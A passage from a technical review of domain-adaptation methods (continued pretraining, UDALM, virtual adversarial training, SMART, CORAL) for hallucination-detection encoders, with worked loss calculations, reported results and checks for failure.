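where *n* and *m* are the amounts of source and target data in a batch. Karouzos and colleagues used 4 source and 32 target reviews per batch, so λ was 1/9. With a classification loss of 0.4 and a masking loss of 2.0, the total is 0.04 + 1.78 = 1.82, nearly all of it from masking. The classifier still learned its task well, and UDALM's accuracy on source reviews remained high.

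The UDALM paper tested the method on sentiment in Amazon reviews, using 2,000 labelled reviews and up to 20,000 unlabelled ones per product type. Average accuracy over twelve pairs of domains was 89.93% for source-only training, 90.78% for DAPT and 91.74% for UDALM. DAPT beat source-only training on eleven of the twelve pairs, and UDALM beat DAPT on eleven. UDALM's accuracy also varied less between runs, with an average standard deviation of 0.38 points, compared with 0.67 for DAPT. These gains are small but consistent, and the source-only control makes them easier to trust than most results in this area.

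UDALM still helped when the researchers limited the target text to between 500 and 14,000 reviews. Three of Leemann and colleagues' four datasets fall within that range, so a few thousand texts may be enough if the model trains on them repeatedly. Training at this scale takes little compute. For each pair of domains, pretraining took two hours on two consumer graphics cards, and fine-tuning took an hour on one.

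The mixed loss also needs no target labels, so a team can use it to decide when to stop. On the reviews, stopping at its minimum worked as well as training for a fixed ten epochs.

*MixedPEFT* (Rawhani, Karaboğa and colleagues, 2026) later applied the idea to NLI. It froze BERT's original weights and trained small added modules amounting to 7% of the model's parameters. Training follows the same two phases as UDALM and uses the same rule to weight the losses. Because MNLI genres are similar in size, the rule gives the two losses roughly equal weight.

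Across 20 shifts from one MNLI genre to another, MixedPEFT averaged a macro-F1 of 76.39, while a model trained on target labels averaged 79.02. UDApter, which also trains small added modules but penalises differences between source and target features, averaged 74.98. Two fully trained feature-matching methods, including DANN, scored between 75 and 76. An earlier method from the same group as MixedPEFT, which used the same modules but dropped the masking loss during fine-tuning, averaged 75.44. MixedPEFT's gain of 0.95 points over that method is almost the same as UDALM's gain over DAPT on reviews.

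The comparison with other methods calls for caution because Rawhani and colleagues copied the scores of UDApter and the fully trained methods from the UDApter paper instead of rerunning them. They also report no source-only control, so it is unclear how much of the 76.39 came from adaptation. Plain source training might have done nearly as well, since the small drops measured by Calderon and colleagues suggest that MNLI genres are close to one another.

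Further pretraining seems to matter most when the target text is telephone conversations. MixedPEFT beat UDApter by an average of 4.4 points on the four shifts into that domain, but by less than 0.7 on the other sixteen. This fits the pattern in which further pretraining helps most on unfamiliar text, since BERT learned from books and Wikipedia, and transcribed speech looks quite different from either.

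### When continued pretraining helps

Uppaal, Li and Hu (2024), in *How Useful is Continued Pre-Training for Generative Unsupervised Domain Adaptation?*, looked more closely at when the method works. They used T5, which writes its answers as text, so filling in blanks and choosing a label are both text-generation tasks. They first trained T5 to fill in blanks in source and target text, then trained it on the task using source labels.

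On the same 20 MNLI shifts, this procedure averaged 74.12% accuracy. UDApter, rerun on T5, averaged 70.19%, and training on labels from both domains gave 78.14%. Continued pretraining beat UDApter on 15 of the 20 shifts. Part of its lead comes from the shift from fiction to government reports, where UDApter's accuracy had a standard deviation of 23 points between runs. Without that shift, the lead narrows from 3.9 to 2.8 points. The lead was again largest on telephone conversations, averaging 6.8 points. On Amazon reviews the two methods were statistically indistinguishable, at 89.3% and 89.0%.

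These averages also lack a source-only control, but an experiment on one pair of review domains partly makes up for it. Uppaal and colleagues changed only the text that T5 read in the first phase, before fine-tuning it on clothing reviews and testing it on film reviews:

| Text read in the first phase | Accuracy on clothing (source) | Accuracy on films (target) |
|---|---|---|
| Clothing reviews only | 93.3% | 76.5% |
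| Film reviews only | 92.9% | 82.3% |
| Both | 93.5% | 83.3% |

Adding target text raised target accuracy by 6.8 points and barely changed source accuracy, even though T5's original training data probably included film reviews. With 400 test reviews, a gain that large is unlikely to be due to chance. The additional one-point gain from training on both kinds of review could easily be noise.

High masking rates left source accuracy largely intact but sharply reduced target accuracy, because too little of each target text was left unmasked. Rates below the usual 15% also lowered target accuracy, apparently because the model had fewer masked words to learn from. The 10% rate in the grounding experiments of Leemann and colleagues was therefore probably somewhat low, though this is unlikely to have mattered as much as the single pass.

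Uppaal and colleagues also offer an explanation of why predicting words helps with classification. In "I really _ the movie, it was a fascinating watch", the model can fill the gap only by noticing that "fascinating" is positive, and so it practises sentiment analysis without any labels. To test this, they measured how strongly each word is associated with a label using pointwise mutual information,

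PMI(word, label) = log [ p(word, label) / (p(word) · p(label)) ],

which is zero when the two are independent and grows as the word becomes a stronger sign of the label. They then masked only the words with the highest scores or only those with the lowest, and fine-tuned on a few labelled examples. Predicting the informative words gave better accuracy than predicting the uninformative ones in both domains. On the target, random masking did best of all. The informative words of clothing and film reviews differ, and random masking covered a mixture of both.

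This explanation gives less reason for optimism about grounding. "Loved" signals a positive review wherever it appears, but whether "in 2019" is grounded depends on the evidence, and few words in a claim reveal its label on their own. MNLI lies somewhere in between, because its crowd workers often wrote contradictions by adding a negation, which makes a word like "never" a clue to the label. A detector may still benefit from learning what the target's terms mean, but language modelling probably gives it less practice at its task than it gives a sentiment classifier.

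### A biomedical comparison

In *Domain-Specific Hallucination Detection in Large Language Models*, Chundru and Biswas (2026) report the largest difference linked to domain pretraining in hallucination detection. They fine-tuned DeBERTa-v3 on 21,000 examples from HaluEval, a benchmark of answers, dialogues and summaries with hallucinations that ChatGPT was prompted to write. The detector's ROC-AUC was 0.977 on held-out HaluEval examples but 0.515, barely above chance, on SciFact, a set of biomedical claims paired with research abstracts. Its F1 on SciFact was 0.517, the score a detector gets by flagging every claim when 35% are hallucinated.

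They then tried three ways of using 484 labelled SciFact pairs. One replaced DeBERTa with PubMedBERT, an encoder pretrained on biomedical abstracts and full papers.

| Starting model | SciFact labels used | ROC-AUC on SciFact |
|---|---|---|
| DeBERTa-v3 trained on HaluEval | 0 | 0.515 |
| DeBERTa-v3 | 484 | 0.582 |
| DeBERTa-v3 trained on HaluEval | 484 | 0.610 |
| PubMedBERT | 484 | 0.808 |

The test set has only 106 items. By the Hanley–McNeil formula, the uncertainty is about ±0.08 for PubMedBERT and ±0.11 for DeBERTa trained on the same labels. The gap of 0.23 between them is too large to dismiss as sampling error, but the gap between 0.582 and 0.610 could easily be sampling error.

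Chundru and Biswas conclude that the pretraining corpus matters more than the fine-tuning data. Their result supports pretraining on a large body of domain text, but part of the gap may have another explanation. In the same study, DeBERTa failed to learn HaluEval from 2,100 examples, with an F1 of 0.01. It may have failed to learn from 484 SciFact pairs for the same reason, regardless of how much it knew about biomedicine. The two encoders also differ in architecture and pretraining method.

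This also isn't unsupervised adaptation, because all three fine-tuned models learned from target labels. To find out whether biomedical knowledge helps a detector that learned about hallucinations from general text, someone would still need to fine-tune PubMedBERT on HaluEval and test it on SciFact without using any SciFact labels. PubMedBERT also differs from a model that a team could produce with a few thousand logged prompts. Its developers trained it from scratch on a huge corpus and gave it a biomedical token vocabulary, while DAPT keeps the encoder's original vocabulary. If a team's target domain already has a specialised encoder, fine-tuning that encoder on source labels is easy to try and probably more promising than a single light pass of DAPT.

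### Signs of failure

The earliest sign that the model has learned little about the domain appears before fine-tuning, when the masking loss on held-out target text hardly falls during step 3. In Gururangan and colleagues' experiments, this loss fell from 1.32 to 0.99 on biomedical papers, which raised the geometric mean probability of the correct token from 27% to 37%. On news, the loss rose slightly, from 1.08 to 1.16. A flat loss can mean that the run was too short or that the encoder already modelled this kind of text well, and a longer run helps only in the first case.

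DAPT also tends to make a model forget some of what it learned from general text. RoBERTa's masked-language-modelling loss on general text rose from 1.19 to 1.63 after DAPT on biomedical papers, and to 2.07 after DAPT on Amazon reviews instead. This can matter even if the detector will be used only on target text, because the source pairs used to train it to recognise entailment are often general text.

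Losing NLI skill is a more serious problem. Word prediction can overwrite the weights that a trained detector uses to compare evidence with claims, and step 4 then has to rebuild that skill from the available source labels. The DeBERTa detector of Leemann and colleagues had originally learned from a large collection of datasets, but after masked pretraining it relearned the task from one pass over MNLI. In a separate experiment on RAGTruth, they found that masked pretraining did worse than plain fine-tuning with each of three sets of source data. A team can check for this loss by comparing the adapted detector with the source-only control on held-out *source* pairs. If the adapted detector is clearly worse, its knowledge of the target is unlikely to make up for the lost skill. Starting from an encoder that has not yet learned NLI avoids the problem, provided the team has enough source labels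 to teach the task. Training only small added modules, as in MixedPEFT, limits how much the model can forget.

Conversely, fine-tuning can erase the target knowledge. To check for this, a team can save the word-prediction layer from step 3, reattach it after step 4 and measure the masking loss on target text again. Some increase is normal because the layer no longer matches the encoder exactly, but a return to the original loss suggests that little of the target knowledge remains. In that case, UDALM's mixed loss is the obvious thing to try.

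Finally, a detector familiar with the target's style may start to accept any claim that sounds typical of the domain. Detectors can score well while making little use of the evidence. When Chundru and Biswas removed the evidence from HaluEval's question-answering examples, their detector's F1 fell only from 0.97 to 0.96, although on summaries it fell from 0.96 to 0.73. A team can test for this problem without labels by pairing each target claim with evidence from an unrelated document. Almost none of these pairs are grounded, so if the adapted detector scores them as more grounded than the source-only control does, it is probably relying on the claims' style.

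## Virtual adversarial training: stable outputs under small perturbations

DAPT trains the encoder on new text before it learns to detect hallucinations. VAT instead adds a penalty to the fine-tuning loss that is large when a tiny change to an input would change the detector's output a lot. *Distributional Smoothing with Virtual Adversarial Training* (Miyato, Maeda and colleagues, 2015) introduced the method and tested it on images.

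A tiny change is harder to define for text than for images. A pixel can become slightly brighter, but no word lies 1% of the way from "dismissed" to "allowed". However, an encoder's first layer replaces each token with a word embedding, a vector of several hundred numbers that can change by any amount. *Adversarial Training Methods for Semi-Supervised Text Classification* (Miyato, Dai and Goodfellow, 2016) therefore perturbs the embeddings. A perturbed embedding matches no real word, so an attacker who can only type text could not produce it. For this reason, the paper proposes the method only as a way to make text classifiers generalise better, not as a defence against attacks.

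### One training step

Let *x* be the sequence of word embeddings for an evidence–claim pair, and let *p*(*x*) be the detector's output probabilities. A perturbation *r* is a set of small numbers to add to *x*. Each training step has four parts:

1. Run the detector on *x* and record *p*(*x*).
2. Find the perturbation *r*, no larger than a limit ε, that changes the output most.
3. Run the detector on *x* + *r* and measure how far the new output is from *p*(*x*).
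4. Multiply that distance by a weight λ, add it to the classification loss, and update the detector's weights.

The distance is the Kullback–Leibler (KL) divergence, which for two distributions *p* and *q* is

KL(*p* ‖ *q*) = Σ *p*ₖ ln(*p*ₖ / *q*ₖ), summed over the classes *k*.

Suppose the detector gives a claim a 0.9 probability of being grounded, and the worst perturbation lowers this to 0.6. The divergence of (0.9, 0.1) from (0.6, 0.4) is

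0.9 ln(0.9/0.6) + 0.1 ln(0.1/0.4) = 0.365 − 0.139 = 0.226 nats,

where a nat is the unit that goes with natural logarithms. With λ = 0.5, the penalty adds 0.113 to the loss. If the claim's label is "grounded", its classification loss is −ln 0.9 = 0.105, so the penalty makes up slightly more than half of the total. The update treats *p*(*x*) as fixed, so the penalty pulls the perturbed score of 0.6 towards 0.9 and not the other way round.

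Part 2 needs a trick. The obvious approach is to follow the gradient of the divergence from *r* = 0, but the divergence has its minimum there, so the gradient is zero. Miyato, Maeda and colleagues (2017), in *Virtual Adversarial Training*, used the curvature instead. For small *r*,

KL(*p*(*x*) ‖ *p*(*x* + *r*)) ≈ ½ *r*ᵀ*Hr*,

where *H* is the matrix of second derivatives. The most damaging direction is the eigenvector of *H* with the largest eigenvalue. Power iteration finds it by starting from a random vector, multiplying by *H*, rescaling to length 1 and repeating. In a two-dimensional example where *H* stretches the first coordinate by 4 and leaves the second unchanged, the vector (0.6, 0.8) becomes (2.4, 0.8), which rescales to (0.95, 0.32). After one multiplication it is already close to the right answer, (1, 0).

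For an 800-token input to a base-size encoder, *H* would have more than 600,000 rows, but the method never builds it. The gradient of the divergence at a very small random displacement is proportional to *H* times that displacement, so each multiplication takes one backward pass. Scaling the result to length ε gives *r*. One multiplication was enough in the 2017 experiments, where the error rate on the image benchmark CIFAR-10 was 14.18% with one and 14.25% with four. A single multiplication suffices when the largest eigenvalue is much larger than the next, and Miyato and colleagues warn that other models and datasets may need more.

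Random noise takes less computation, but in a space with so many dimensions a random vector is almost perpendicular to the direction that changes the model's output most. With 4,000 labelled CIFAR-10 images and a smaller network, the error rate was 18.56% with random perturbations and 14.87% with VAT.

### Training on unlabelled text

Ordinary adversarial training searches for the perturbation that most reduces the probability of the correct label, so it works only on labelled examples. VAT uses the model's own prediction *p*(*x*) in place of the label, which is why its inventors called it "virtual". The penalty can therefore include target pairs. With *N* labelled source pairs and *J* unlabelled target pairs, the full objective to minimise is

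(1/*N*) Σ ℓ(*f*(*x*), *y*) + λ · (1/(*N* + *J*)) Σ max KL(*p*(*x*) ‖ *p*(*x* + *r*)),

where the first sum runs over source pairs, the second runs over source and target pairs, and each maximum is over perturbations with ‖*r*‖ ≤ ε.

The 2016 text experiments included IMDB film reviews, with 25,000 labelled and 50,000 unlabelled reviews for training. VAT reduced the error rate of a recurrent network from 7.39% to 5.91%. The network had already been pretrained as a language model on the same reviews, so VAT provided a benefit beyond that of pretraining. However, the labelled, unlabelled and test reviews all came from one collection, so the result shows only that VAT can make good use of unlabelled text when the domain stays the same.

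Virtual labels are less trustworthy in a new domain. Miyato and colleagues justify them by arguing that a model's predictions should be close to the truth when it has many labelled examples. A detector may have many labelled examples from the source domain, but it has none from the target domain. If it wrongly gives a hallucinated target claim a score of 0.9, the penalty trains it to give nearby inputs similar scores, which reinforces the mistake.

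### The smoothness and cluster assumptions

VAT assumes that inputs close together in embedding space have the same label. When used on unlabelled data, it also assumes that inputs form dense groups, each with a single label, so good decision boundaries run through the sparse regions between groups (the cluster assumption).

The penalty moves the boundary into those regions because it is largest for inputs near the boundary, where a small push can change the prediction. Miyato and colleagues' 2017 paper demonstrates this with eight labelled points and 1,000 unlabelled ones in two dimensions. Early in training, the classifier gave different labels to points in the same cluster. Later, the boundary moved away from the data and each cluster took on the label of its few labelled points. *A DIRT-T Approach to Unsupervised Domain Adaptation* (Shu, Bui and colleagues, 2018) extended this reasoning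 to domain adaptation, applying the penalty to both source and target images alongside domain-adversarial training.

Grounding fits the cluster assumption less well than sentiment does. Positive and negative reviews often differ in many words, so they may well form separate groups. Evidence–claim pairs are more likely to group by topic, prompt template or generator, and each group would contain both grounded and ungrounded claims. A small edit, such as changing 2018 to 2019, can reverse the label while hardly moving the input.

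Word embeddings can also place opposites close together. After language-model pretraining on the IMDB reviews, "bad" was among the ten nearest neighbours of "good" in the baseline model, probably because both words fit the same sentences. Different years also fit the same sentences, as do different quantities. A perturbation much shorter than the distance between two words does no harm, but a longer one could train the detector to ignore the difference between them.

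### SMART and SiFT

*SMART* (Jiang, He and colleagues, 2019) adapts VAT to the fine-tuning of pretrained language models. It measures the divergence in both directions and adds the results. In the example above, the reverse divergence is 0.311, so the total is 0.538 instead of 0.226. SMART also limits each coordinate of the perturbation separately. This forces the search to spread the change across the evidence and the claim, whereas a limit on overall length would let it concentrate the whole perturbation on one decisive word. The search starts from random noise, takes one step up the gradient and clips any coordinate that exceeds its limit.

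SMART adds a second penalty, Bregman proximal point optimisation, which discourages sudden changes in the model. It compares the model's outputs with those of a running average of its earlier versions on the same inputs. This could help a detector that has already been trained on NLI and might lose some of that ability during adaptation.

Jiang and colleagues trained BERT-base with each penalty removed in turn. The table gives accuracy on MNLI and on RTE, an entailment dataset with only 2,500 training pairs.

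| Training method | MNLI | RTE |
|---|---|---|
| Ordinary fine-tuning | 84.5 | 63.5 |
| SMART | 85.6 | 71.2 |
| SMART without the smoothness penalty | 84.8 | 70.8 |
| SMART without the proximal penalty | 85.4 | 71.2 |

On MNLI, the smoothness penalty accounts for most of the 1.1-point gain. On RTE, either penalty alone gives nearly all of the much larger gain. This suggests that training on the small dataset needed some regularization, and that the smoothness penalty was only one way to provide it.

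MNLI's second test set measures NLI performance under domain shift, because its genres are absent from the training set. SMART raised BERT's accuracy on this set from 84.4% to 86.0%, a bigger gain than on the familiar genres. Jiang and colleagues take this as a sign that SMART alleviates domain shift, but it is more likely that SMART improved NLI performance in general, since ordinary BERT lost only 0.1 points between the two test sets and so had almost no loss from the shift to recover.

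The other NLI experiments with SMART used labels from the dataset they were tested on. On ANLI, a collection of examples that people wrote to fool existing models, RoBERTa-large scored 57.1% with SMART, compared with a published 53.7% without it. Nearly all of the gain came from examples in the third and last round of data collection, and accuracy on the first round fell by 1.4 points. Another experiment, which the paper calls domain adaptation, fine-tuned a multi-task model on 23 to 549,367 labelled target examples. Adding SMART raised accuracy by 0.1 to 0.8 points. These results make SMART a reasonable choice for supervised fine-tuning, but they don't show how it affects a detector trained without target labels.

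*DeBERTa* (He, Liu and colleagues, 2020) introduced scale-invariant fine-tuning (SiFT). Word vectors differ in length, and a perturbation of length 0.1 changes a vector of length 0.5 by 20% but a vector of length 2 by only 5%. SiFT therefore normalises the vectors before perturbing them. The 2016 text experiments also normalised embeddings, but to stop the network from making a fixed-size perturbation harmless by learning very large embeddings.

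According to the DeBERTa paper, word-vector lengths vary more in larger models, which makes adversarial training unstable. The paper also reports that normalising these vectors helps larger models more. It applied SiFT only to a model with 1.5 billion parameters and gave no score for that model without SiFT. SiFT may therefore have little advantage over ordinary VAT for a small detector.

### Training on source inputs alone

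Leemann and colleagues used SiFT in their main comparison of adaptation methods for grounding, and SMART in a separate experiment on RAGTruth. Leemann and colleagues give the objective as

E[ℓ(*f*(*x*), *y*)] + λ · E[max KL(*f*(*x* + δ), *f*(*x*))],

where δ is the perturbation and both averages are over *source* inputs. The target text does not appear anywhere in this objective. With the same source data and settings, the method would produce the same detector for court documents as for sales emails, apart from random variation between runs.

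This makes it a test of whether general robustness carries over to new domains. It could help if target inputs differed from source inputs only by small changes in the embeddings, but new templates, longer documents and specialist vocabulary change the inputs far more than the perturbations do. The cluster assumption can't help either, because nothing in the objective moves the decision boundary away from target inputs. A poor result would therefore be weak evidence against VAT with target text, and a good result would not show that the detector had adapted to the target domain.

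The experiments used the same single pass over MNLI as the DAPT runs, with λ = 0.5. Leemann and colleagues chose λ with a coarse grid search and later varied the penalty weights of their adaptation methods, but found no configuration that improved the detector significantly. Their description omits the perturbation size, which affects the penalty's strength as much as λ does.

Including target pairs in the penalty requires a small code change. Another option is to apply VAT during masked-word prediction, as Liu, Cheng and colleagues (2020) did in *Adversarial Training for Large Neural Language Models*. The virtual label is useful there because words other than the original are often plausible in a masked position. They pretrained BERT on Wikipedia for a million steps and applied the penalty in the second half. After ordinary fine-tuning, this model scored 85.8% on MNLI's familiar genres and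 86.1% on the unfamiliar ones. A control model trained without the penalty for about the same time scored 85.0% and 84.8%.

The model also improved F1 for recognising names in biomedical text by 0.8 to 2.3 points on three datasets, although the BERT it was compared with had trained for less time. Since the pretraining text was Wikipedia, these gains again reflect general robustness. A team already running DAPT could add the same penalty while training on target text, but it should compare the result with DAPT alone run for the same computing time.

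### Settings and signs of failure

For small perturbations, the penalty is roughly

½ · λ · ε² · (the largest eigenvalue of *H*),

so doubling ε has the same effect as quadrupling λ. Miyato and colleagues recommend tuning ε first, and they kept λ at 1 in all their 2017 benchmark experiments.

A value of ε from one paper can't be reused in another model without accounting for the scale of the embeddings. In the IMDB experiments, an ε of 5.0 worked well with normalised embeddings of 256 numbers per word. The embeddings of an average 239-word review then have a combined norm of about √(239 × 256) = 247, so the perturbation changes the input by about 2%. SMART's limit is 0.00001 per coordinate, and a typical coordinate of a BERT word embedding is around 0.05, so the change is about 0.02%. Because the penalty grows with the square of the perturbation, a perturbation this small may have almost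 no effect.

The simplest check is to log the divergence separately from the classification loss. If λ times the divergence is thousands of times smaller than the classification loss, the run is effectively ordinary fine-tuning. Rounding can also make the divergence negligible. In the common 16-bit number format, neighbouring values near 0.05 are about 0.00003 apart, so adding 0.00001 to a coordinate often leaves it unchanged. Keeping the embeddings and the perturbation in 32-bit format prevents this, though rounding in later layers can still hide the perturbation's effect.

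A perturbation can also be too large. The best setting for CIFAR-10 produced almost totally corrupted images, and larger values forced the classifier to keep its outputs stable across images that no longer looked natural. Perturbed text embeddings can't be viewed like images, but one can look up the real word nearest to each. If that word often differs from the original, the penalty is training the detector to treat different words as equivalent.

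Too strong a penalty over-smooths the scores. A detector that gives every pair the same score has zero penalty, so a high λ or ε pushes the scores toward a single value. For example, they may all fall between 0.4 and 0.7 when the source-only control's scores range from 0.05 to 0.98. If the ranking is intact, ROC-AUC won't change, but a fixed threshold may stop working. If ROC-AUC on held-out source pairs also falls below the control's, the detector has lost useful distinctions and needs a weaker penalty.

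VAT slows training but not the finished detector. Liu and colleagues used one search step, which added two forward passes and one backward pass to each training step. Their time-matched control ran for 1.6 million steps, while the VAT model ran for 500,000 ordinary and 500,000 adversarial steps, which implies that an adversarial step took about 2.2 times as long as an ordinary one. Adding target pairs slows training further, especially if each batch contains many more of them than labelled pairs.

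The divergence needs no labels, so a team can measure it on held-out target pairs for both the VAT detector and the source-only control, using the same ε. If VAT has lowered the divergence on source pairs but not on target pairs, the smoothness has not carried over to the target domain, and the natural next step is to include target text in the penalty. If VAT has lowered it on both but the detector is no more accurate than the control on a labelled target test set, sensitivity to small perturbations probably did not cause its errors.

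## CORAL: matching the covariances of source and target features

Unlike the version of VAT that Leemann and colleagues tested, CORAL uses target text. It measures how the features in the pooled vector *h* vary together in each domain, then tries to remove the difference.

The covariance of two features is roughly the average product of their deviations from their means. It is positive when both features tend to be high on the same inputs, negative when one tends to be high and the other low, and near zero when neither pattern holds. Suppose one feature of *h* tracks the length of a claim and another tracks how many of its words appear in the evidence. In news summaries, longer claims might copy more from the evidence, so the covariance would be positive. In chatbot answers, longer claims might contain more of the chatbot's own words, so it would be negative. A detector trained on the summaries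 may have learned to rely on the two features rising together.

With *d* features, the covariance matrix *C* has *d* rows and *d* columns. The diagonal holds each feature's variance, and every other entry holds the covariance of one pair. For two features with a variance of 1 in both domains, a correlation of +0.5 in the source and −0.5 in the target, the matrices are

*C*ₛ = [1, 0.5; 0.5, 1] and *C*ₜ = [1, −0.5; −0.5, 1],

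where a semicolon starts a new row. Standardising each feature separately would not help here, because every variance is already 1.

### The original method: whitening and recolouring

Sun, Feng and Saenko (2015), in *Return of Frustratingly Easy Domain Adaptation*, proposed CORAL as a transformation of fixed features, with no retraining of the network that produces them:

1. Standardise the features, so that each has a mean of 0 in both domains.
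2. Whiten the source features by multiplying them by *C*ₛ^(−1/2). They are now uncorrelated and have a variance of 1.
3. Recolour them by multiplying by *C*ₜ^(1/2), which gives them the target's covariance.
4. Train a classifier on the transformed source features with their original labels, and apply it to the target features as they are.

In the example, the source points have variance 1.5 along the diagonal on which both features rise together and 0.5 across it. The target points have variance 0.5 along that diagonal and 1.5 across it. Whitening and recolouring therefore shrink the source points along the diagonal by a factor of √(0.5/1.5) = 0.58 and stretch them across it by √(1.5/0.5) = 1.73. A source point at (1, 1) moves to (0.58, 0.58), a point at (1, −1) moves to (1.73, −1.73), and both keep their labels.

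The published algorithm adds 1 to every variance before whitening and recolouring, to keep the calculation stable when some directions have almost no variance. In the two-feature example, this would change the source correlation only from +0.5 to +0.04, whereas the target correlation is −0.5. Sun and colleagues found that adding 1 made little difference to accuracy on images, probably because their network features had directions with variances far above 1. On features with small variances, adding 1 could cancel much of the adaptation.

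The researchers argue that whitening both domains, though seemingly simpler, fails because source and target features tend to occupy different subspaces. They also found that moving the source towards the target works better than the reverse, possibly because the classifier then learns from the target's structure as well as the source's labels.

On Office, a benchmark of photographs of office objects from three domains, CORAL raised average accuracy from 65.5% to 69.4% with features from a fine-tuned image network. The gain was smaller for sentiment in Amazon reviews, represented by counts of 400 words, where accuracy rose from 76.7% to 78.0%. Giving more weight to source reviews that resembled the target reached 77.8%, while three more elaborate methods fell 5 to 14 points below the unadapted classifier. Sun and colleagues suggest that CORAL helped less on text because word counts are sparse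 and only weakly correlated. Encoder features are dense, so they may suit CORAL better, but Sun and colleagues left that test to future work.

### Deep CORAL: the mismatch as a training loss

Sun and Saenko (2016), in *Deep CORAL*, turned the difference between the covariances into a penalty, so that the network itself learns features that match:

L_CORAL = ‖*C*ₛ − *C*ₜ‖²_F / (4*d*²)

The squared Frobenius norm in the numerator is the sum of the squared entries of *C*ₛ − *C*ₜ. In the example, this matrix has 0 on the diagonal and 1 in the other two entries, so the sum is 1² + 1² = 2. With *d* = 2, the divisor is 4 × 2² = 16, and the loss is 2/16 = 0.125.

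One training step goes as follows:

1. Draw a batch of labelled source pairs and a batch of unlabelled target pairs.
2. Run both through the same encoder and collect their feature vectors.
3. Compute the classification loss on the source batch.
4. Subtract each batch's own mean from its vectors, then compute the two covariance matrices and the CORAL loss.
5. Multiply the CORAL loss by a weight λ, add it to the classification loss, and update the encoder and classifier.

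With λ = 0.5, the penalty in the example adds 0.0625 to the total loss. Its gradient pulls a source vector at (1, 1) towards the centre and pushes one at (1, −1) outwards, the same directions as whitening and recolouring. It moves target vectors in the opposite directions, so the two domains meet in between, whereas the original method moves only the source.

Without the classification loss, the encoder could map every input to the same point, which would make the CORAL loss zero and the features useless, as Sun and Saenko point out. A milder version of this is harder to notice. Halving every feature divides the covariances by 4 and the CORAL loss by 16, although the domains match no better. The output layer can compensate with larger weights. Layer normalisation, which DeBERTa applies at the end of each layer, limits this shrinking but does not rule it out.

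On Office, Deep CORAL averaged 72.1% accuracy over six shifts, compared with 70.1% for the same network trained only on source labels and 70.4% for the original CORAL. The largest gain, from 61.6% to 66.4%, was on the shift from Amazon's product photographs to webcam images. On that shift, the distance between the covariances was at least 100 times larger after training without the penalty than with it. Ordinary fine-tuning can thus increase the distance between the domains, and much of the penalty's effect is to prevent this.

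### What a loss of zero can hide

Step 4 subtracts each batch's own mean, so the Deep CORAL loss does not measure differences between the source and target means. If a target prompt template adds the same offset to every target vector, the covariances and the loss stay the same, even when the offset pushes every target claim below the detector's threshold. The original CORAL method avoids this problem by standardising the features first, but Deep CORAL omits that step.

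For a detector with two output classes and a linear last layer, a constant offset in *h* adds the same amount to every claim's log-odds. The ranking and ROC-AUC stay the same, and a new threshold corrects for the offset. If the offset differs between kinds of target input, the ranking can get worse too. One remedy is to also penalise the distance between the source and target means. *A Survey of Unsupervised Domain Adaptation for Visual Recognition* (2021) lists a method by Rahman and colleagues that combines covariance alignment with a measure of the difference in means. However, matching the means can do harm under label shift, when they should differ.

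Covariances can also match exactly while the labels are arranged differently. Suppose the feature vectors in both domains fall equally often on the four points (1, 1), (1, −1), (−1, 1) and (−1, −1). A source claim is grounded when its first feature is positive, while a target claim is grounded when its second feature is positive. The covariances are identical, so the loss is zero, but a detector that uses the first feature would be right on only half of the target claims. Matching the means or any other statistic of the unlabelled features would not help, because the two feature distributions are the same.

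The penalty can also miss less extreme mismatches. The source features might form two tight clusters, one grounded and one ungrounded, while the target features form a single cloud with the same covariance. *Correlation Alignment for Unsupervised Domain Adaptation* (2016), by CORAL's inventors, acknowledges that the method captures only second-order statistics (variances and covariances) and may not preserve higher-order structure such as clusters. One extension in the survey, joint discriminative domain alignment, adds a loss that encourages class structure in the features. For a grounding detector, though, the source labels are the only guide to which clusters should form.

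### Layer, batch size and weight

Sun and Saenko applied the penalty to the network's final outputs, one number for each of 31 object categories. An NLI detector has only three outputs, so their covariance matrix would be easy to estimate. But the penalty would act directly on the predictions, whose spread depends on the share of grounded claims. Leemann and colleagues instead applied it to the embeddings from the last encoder layer.

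UDApter, one of the methods in the MixedPEFT comparison, applies its penalty at every layer of BERT. In *UDAPTER*, Malik, Kashyap and colleagues (2023) found that domains differ more in the higher layers, and that removing the added modules from the first six layers barely affected performance. The later layers therefore seem a reasonable place for the penalty.

Malik and colleagues also ran the source-only control that the MixedPEFT comparison lacked. On the same 20 MNLI shifts, modules trained only on source labels averaged an F1 of 74.45. UDApter, which also matches features, averaged 74.98, a gain of only 0.53 points, and scored higher on 18 of the 20 shifts. These experiments measured the distance between domains with multi-kernel maximum mean discrepancy instead of CORAL. That measure can detect more kinds of difference than covariance can, but they report in a footnote that CORAL performed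 similarly.

Batch size matters more for CORAL than for ordinary training because CORAL estimates a whole covariance matrix from each batch. Leemann and colleagues used batches of 64. They call their model DeBERTaV2, but the checkpoint they link to, tasksource's *deberta-base-long-nli*, is a base-size model. Its weights take up 738 MB, which is consistent with the 184 million parameters of DeBERTa-v3-base. Microsoft lists that model's hidden size as 768.

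A covariance matrix for 768 features has 295,296 distinct entries. After subtraction of the mean, a batch of 64 vectors can vary in at most 63 independent directions, so its covariance matrix has a rank of at most 63. In the other 705 directions, the batch shows no variance, even if the domain does vary there. A different batch would span different directions. Shuffling the data and training for longer expose the encoder to more of them, but this does not fully solve the problem, because even all 171 training texts in the smallest of the four target datasets give a rank of at most 170.

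Small batches also produce a positive CORAL loss when the two domains have the same covariance. If the features are independent and normally distributed with a variance of 1, two batches of *n* vectors from the same domain have an expected loss of about 1/(2(*n* − 1)). For comparison, a true difference of 0.1 in a typical covariance entry contributes only 0.1²/4 = 0.0025, because dividing by *d*² averages the squared differences over the entries.

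| Batch size | Highest possible rank (768 features) | Expected loss from sampling noise | Noise relative to the true difference of 0.0025 |
|---|---|---|---|
| 16 | 15 | 0.033 | 13 times |
| 64 | 63 | 0.0079 | 3 times |
| 256 | 255 | 0.0020 | 0.8 times |
| 1,024 | 768 | 0.0005 | 0.2 times |

The noise does not average out over many steps, because the loss squares every difference. The encoder can reduce the noise only by making its features vary less, which does not bring the domains closer together. Sun and Saenko's estimation problem was much easier because they used 31 features and batches of 128.

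A weight chosen for one model can't be carried over to another, because the CORAL loss depends on the scale of the features. Leemann and colleagues chose λ = 0.5 with a coarse grid search. With unit-variance features, batches of 64 and the true difference above, the weighted penalty would be about 0.005, compared with a classification loss of, say, 0.3. If the features were ten times larger, the CORAL loss would be 10,000 times larger, and the same weight would give a penalty of about 50, far larger than the classification loss. In the separate RAGTruth experiment, CORAL scored below plain fine-tuning with all three sets of source data, so either the penalty was large enough to lower the score or the runs differed in some other way.

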